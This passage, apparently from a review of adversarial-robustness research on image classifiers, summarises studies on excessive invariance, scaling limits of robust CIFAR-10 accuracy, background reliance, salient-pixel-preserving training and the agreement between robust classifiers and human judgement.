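A classifier can ignore the difference between a 3 and a 5 and still do well on ordinary test digits. Tramèr and colleagues attribute this to image collections being more regular than the world. For instance, the number of bright pixels is presumably a poor clue to whether a handwritten digit is an 8 in general, but in this collection it is a fairly good one, and changes of up to 0.4 per pixel don't destroy it.

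A simple model shows how a robust classifier can miss a meaningful change. Each image has a true class $z$, which is +1 or −1, and a feature $x_1 = z/2$ that determines the label people give. A second feature, $x_2$, is also +1 or −1. It matches $z$ barely more than half the time in general, but nearly always in a tidy dataset. A change of just over 0.5 can flip the sign of $x_1$ and so change the correct label, but a classifier that uses only $x_2$ keeps its answer under any change of up to 0.99. This classifier scores almost perfectly on the dataset, even under attack, because the test doesn't check whether the correct label has changed.

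If this is the cause, training on more varied images should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on digits that an attacker could perturb and also slightly shift and rotate. These networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an ordinary network.

The idea that classifiers ignore too much comes from *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018), which studied networks without adversarial training. The researchers built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing any information, and uses only the first 1,000 to choose among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The result looked like the second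 photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same class probabilities as the first. By searching, they also found pictures like this for a standard network.

In another experiment, Jacobsen and colleagues added one pixel to each training digit, at a position that revealed which digit it was. A standard network made no errors on the training images. When the extra pixel was missing from the test images, the network got 74% of them wrong, even though the digits were intact. It had learned to use the pixel and ignore the digit. Their remedy is to add a second classifier, which is trained to identify the digit from the numbers the network doesn't use, and to train the network to make this impossible. That lowered the error of their reversible network from 57% to 35%.

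*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that classifiers adversarially trained to resist norm-limited changes are more vulnerable to invariance-based examples than undefended classifiers.

### Attacks that change the right answer

Digits are an easy case because researchers can make digit classifiers robust to large changes. For CIFAR-10 photographs, however, the usual limit on changes is only 8/255 per value, or about 0.03. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) found that attacks within this limit can still change what people see.

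They trained networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted a formula to the results. For generated images of perfect quality, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^\alpha} + \frac{B}{D^\beta} + E,$$

where $L$ is the network's error measure, $N$ is its number of adjustable parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the training set grow, but $E$ remains. From this, Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy under attack will level off at about 90%. Getting there would take around $10^{30}$ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Their best network reached 73.71%.

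To find out why the ceiling wasn't 100%, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that the best network got wrong. Their labels were correct about 64% of the time. If people would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling.

Bartoldson and colleagues called an image valid if one person confidently chose the original object's label, or if two of the four labellers (the three people and GPT-4) chose it. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, or about 2.8% of the test set, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, which suggests that the attack had created a recognisable new object. Most of the rest were too unclear to name. The perturbations came from a robust network, as in Gaziv and colleagues' experiments.

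A classifier that classified these images as people do would therefore be marked wrong. But that penalty doesn't explain why networks score so much lower than people. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49% and people's estimated score to 96.46%, and the gap stays at about 17 points.

The human figures are rough. All three people tested belonged to the research team, which assumed without testing that people would get the easier images right. Their accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the unaltered versions, which implies they also got more than a tenth of the unaltered versions wrong. Some of their errors must therefore come from CIFAR-10's tiny, blurry photographs rather than the attacks. The match between people's score and the predicted ceiling could be partly a coincidence.

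Progress on this test has stalled. RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, measures accuracy under attack, where an ordinary network scores zero. The best score rose from 44% for a well-known 2018 network to 73.71% for Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists in first place. Bunzel reports 75.28% for a modified version of that network under the standard attacks, but a stronger attack lowers it to 73.10%.

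### Relying on the background

When an attacker can easily alter an object, a robust classifier may do better by relying on other parts of the image. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows how this happens in a classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

Suppose one feature describes a bird and another describes the water behind it, and the two always have the same value in the training photographs. As with the two neighbouring pixels on a dog's ear in the previous section, any weights that add up to 1 give the same answers on those photographs. Splitting the weight evenly between the bird and the water makes an attack with an L2 limit 29% weaker than it would be with all the weight on the bird.

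With an L-infinity limit of $\epsilon$, the attacker can change both features by up to $\epsilon$ each, which shifts the total by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the weights' absolute values. Splitting the weight evenly leaves that sum at 1, so the attack is no weaker. But if the background feature's values are three times as large as the bird's, a weight of 1/3 on the background alone gives the same answers and makes the attack two thirds weaker. Adversarial training then favours the background because the bird is the more fragile cue.

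Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 adversarially trained networks, half with L2 limits and half with L-infinity limits. One test compared accuracy on objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class and onto random backgrounds. Random backgrounds lowered accuracy, in relative terms, by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one adversarially trained with an L2 limit of 5. In another test, the networks sorted land birds from water birds after learning from pictures in which 95% of the birds had the matching background. All ten L2 networks lost more accuracy than ordinary ones when the background did not match the bird.

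The evidence is much weaker for L-infinity training, the kind used in most work on robust ImageNet classifiers. Only five of the ten networks trained this way depended more on the background than ordinary networks did in the first test, and only six did in the second. All 20 networks also had one of two related designs.

A test with photographs of household objects taken in people's homes is consistent with the results from the pasted images. Robust networks lost a larger share of their accuracy on these photographs than ordinary networks did. Both kinds lost about the same share on blurred or noisy ImageNet photographs, which keep their usual backgrounds.

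A misleading cue can even raise a classifier's score under attack. Moayeri and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that usually went with certain classes. Networks trained on these images withstood attacks better as long as the test images had the same tints. A reader could not tell from the score that the networks were partly recognising the tint.

### Sparing the important pixels

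Adversarial training also makes classifiers less accurate on unaltered photographs. On ImageNet, Bunzel found that they scored an average of 8.5 percentage points lower than ordinary networks of the same design. One suggested reason is that the training perturbations erase fragile but useful details, so the network never learns to use them.

In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) preserved important details in each training image by computing the usual adversarial perturbation, then setting it to zero at the pixels that matter most. For photographs of birds, they took these pixels either from human-drawn outlines or from an already robust network. With the network, they selected the fewest pixels that accounted for half of its total sensitivity to the image. During testing, the attacker could change any pixel.

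The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of the networks.

| Images and network | Training | Unaltered | Attacked, 1/255 | Attacked, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Usual adversarial training | 74.4 | 68.3 | 28.4 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Sparing computed pixels | 82.3 | 77.7 | 35.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Usual adversarial training | 83.9 | 80.1 | 45.5 |
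| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Sparing computed pixels | 86.1 | 81.3 | 36.5 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Usual adversarial training | 34.6 | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Sparing people's outlines | 52.3 | 42.7 | 5.0 |
| Birds, ResNet-50 | Sparing computed pixels | 57.2 | 44.0 | 1.6 |

Accuracy on unaltered images and resistance to the weakest attacks improved every time, but results under the strongest attacks were mixed. It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from sparing the right pixels, because an older method that trains on milder attacks did slightly better on the birds, in all three columns, than sparing the human-drawn outlines. The computed pixels sometimes included objects other than the bird, such as a hummingbird feeder, so this version may again encourage a network to rely on the surroundings.

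Redgrave and Czajka didn't test their networks on images altered so that people would label them differently. Their method might reduce excessive invariance, since the important parts of each image always stay intact during training, but nobody has shown that it does.

They also asked 330 people whether photographs of birds had been altered. Each person saw examples of untouched and altered pictures, then judged 50 pictures, some untouched and others with perturbations of 1/255 to 8/255. People almost always missed the smallest perturbations, but spotted those of 4/255 more than half the time and those of 8/255 over 80% of the time. People can therefore often see perturbations of 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, at least on larger photographs and when they are looking for changes. Participants weren't asked which bird they saw, so the results don't measure how often such perturbations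 change people's answers.

### Robust networks and people's judgement

Robust networks could still judge images more like people do overall, even if they miss some meaningful changes. Reznik and colleagues tested this with four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers. For each pair of classifiers, a program searched an image generator's output for pictures that the two confidently labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then each chose between the two labels for some of the 1,008 pictures, with ten people judging each picture.

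Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. Guessing would match 50% of the time. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures where all ten people agreed, or when people said they were certain.

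These results sound worse than they are because the four scores had to average 50%: whenever two classifiers give opposite answers and a person picks one, exactly one classifier is right. The more important result is that no classifier stood out from the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier whose judgements matched people's would have scored 85.5% to 87.9% on pictures designed to expose it, well above any of the four.

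Classifiers that the program hadn't targeted give a better measure of the general gap. Reznik and colleagues tested 17 other robust classifiers on all the pictures. On average, these agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that withstood attacks better didn't agree with people noticeably more often.

The test included no ordinary networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training had made the classifiers' judgments more like people's. Other evidence suggests that adversarial training has this effect. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations changed people's answers only when they came from robust networks. In a 2020 study by Tal Golan and colleagues, which used digits and CIFAR-10 classes, people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

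These findings are compatible because adversarial training directly constrains a classifier's answers only close to its training photographs, not on pictures farther away, such as the generated ones, which people still label consistently. Close to the photographs, the classifier is trained to keep its label whether or not the picture still shows the same thing. This can make it use larger and more recognisable patterns. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images in each class look like, instead of only how to tell the classes apart. Such classifiers predicted people's choices better in Golan and colleagues' study, but nobody has yet tested them this way on ImageNet.
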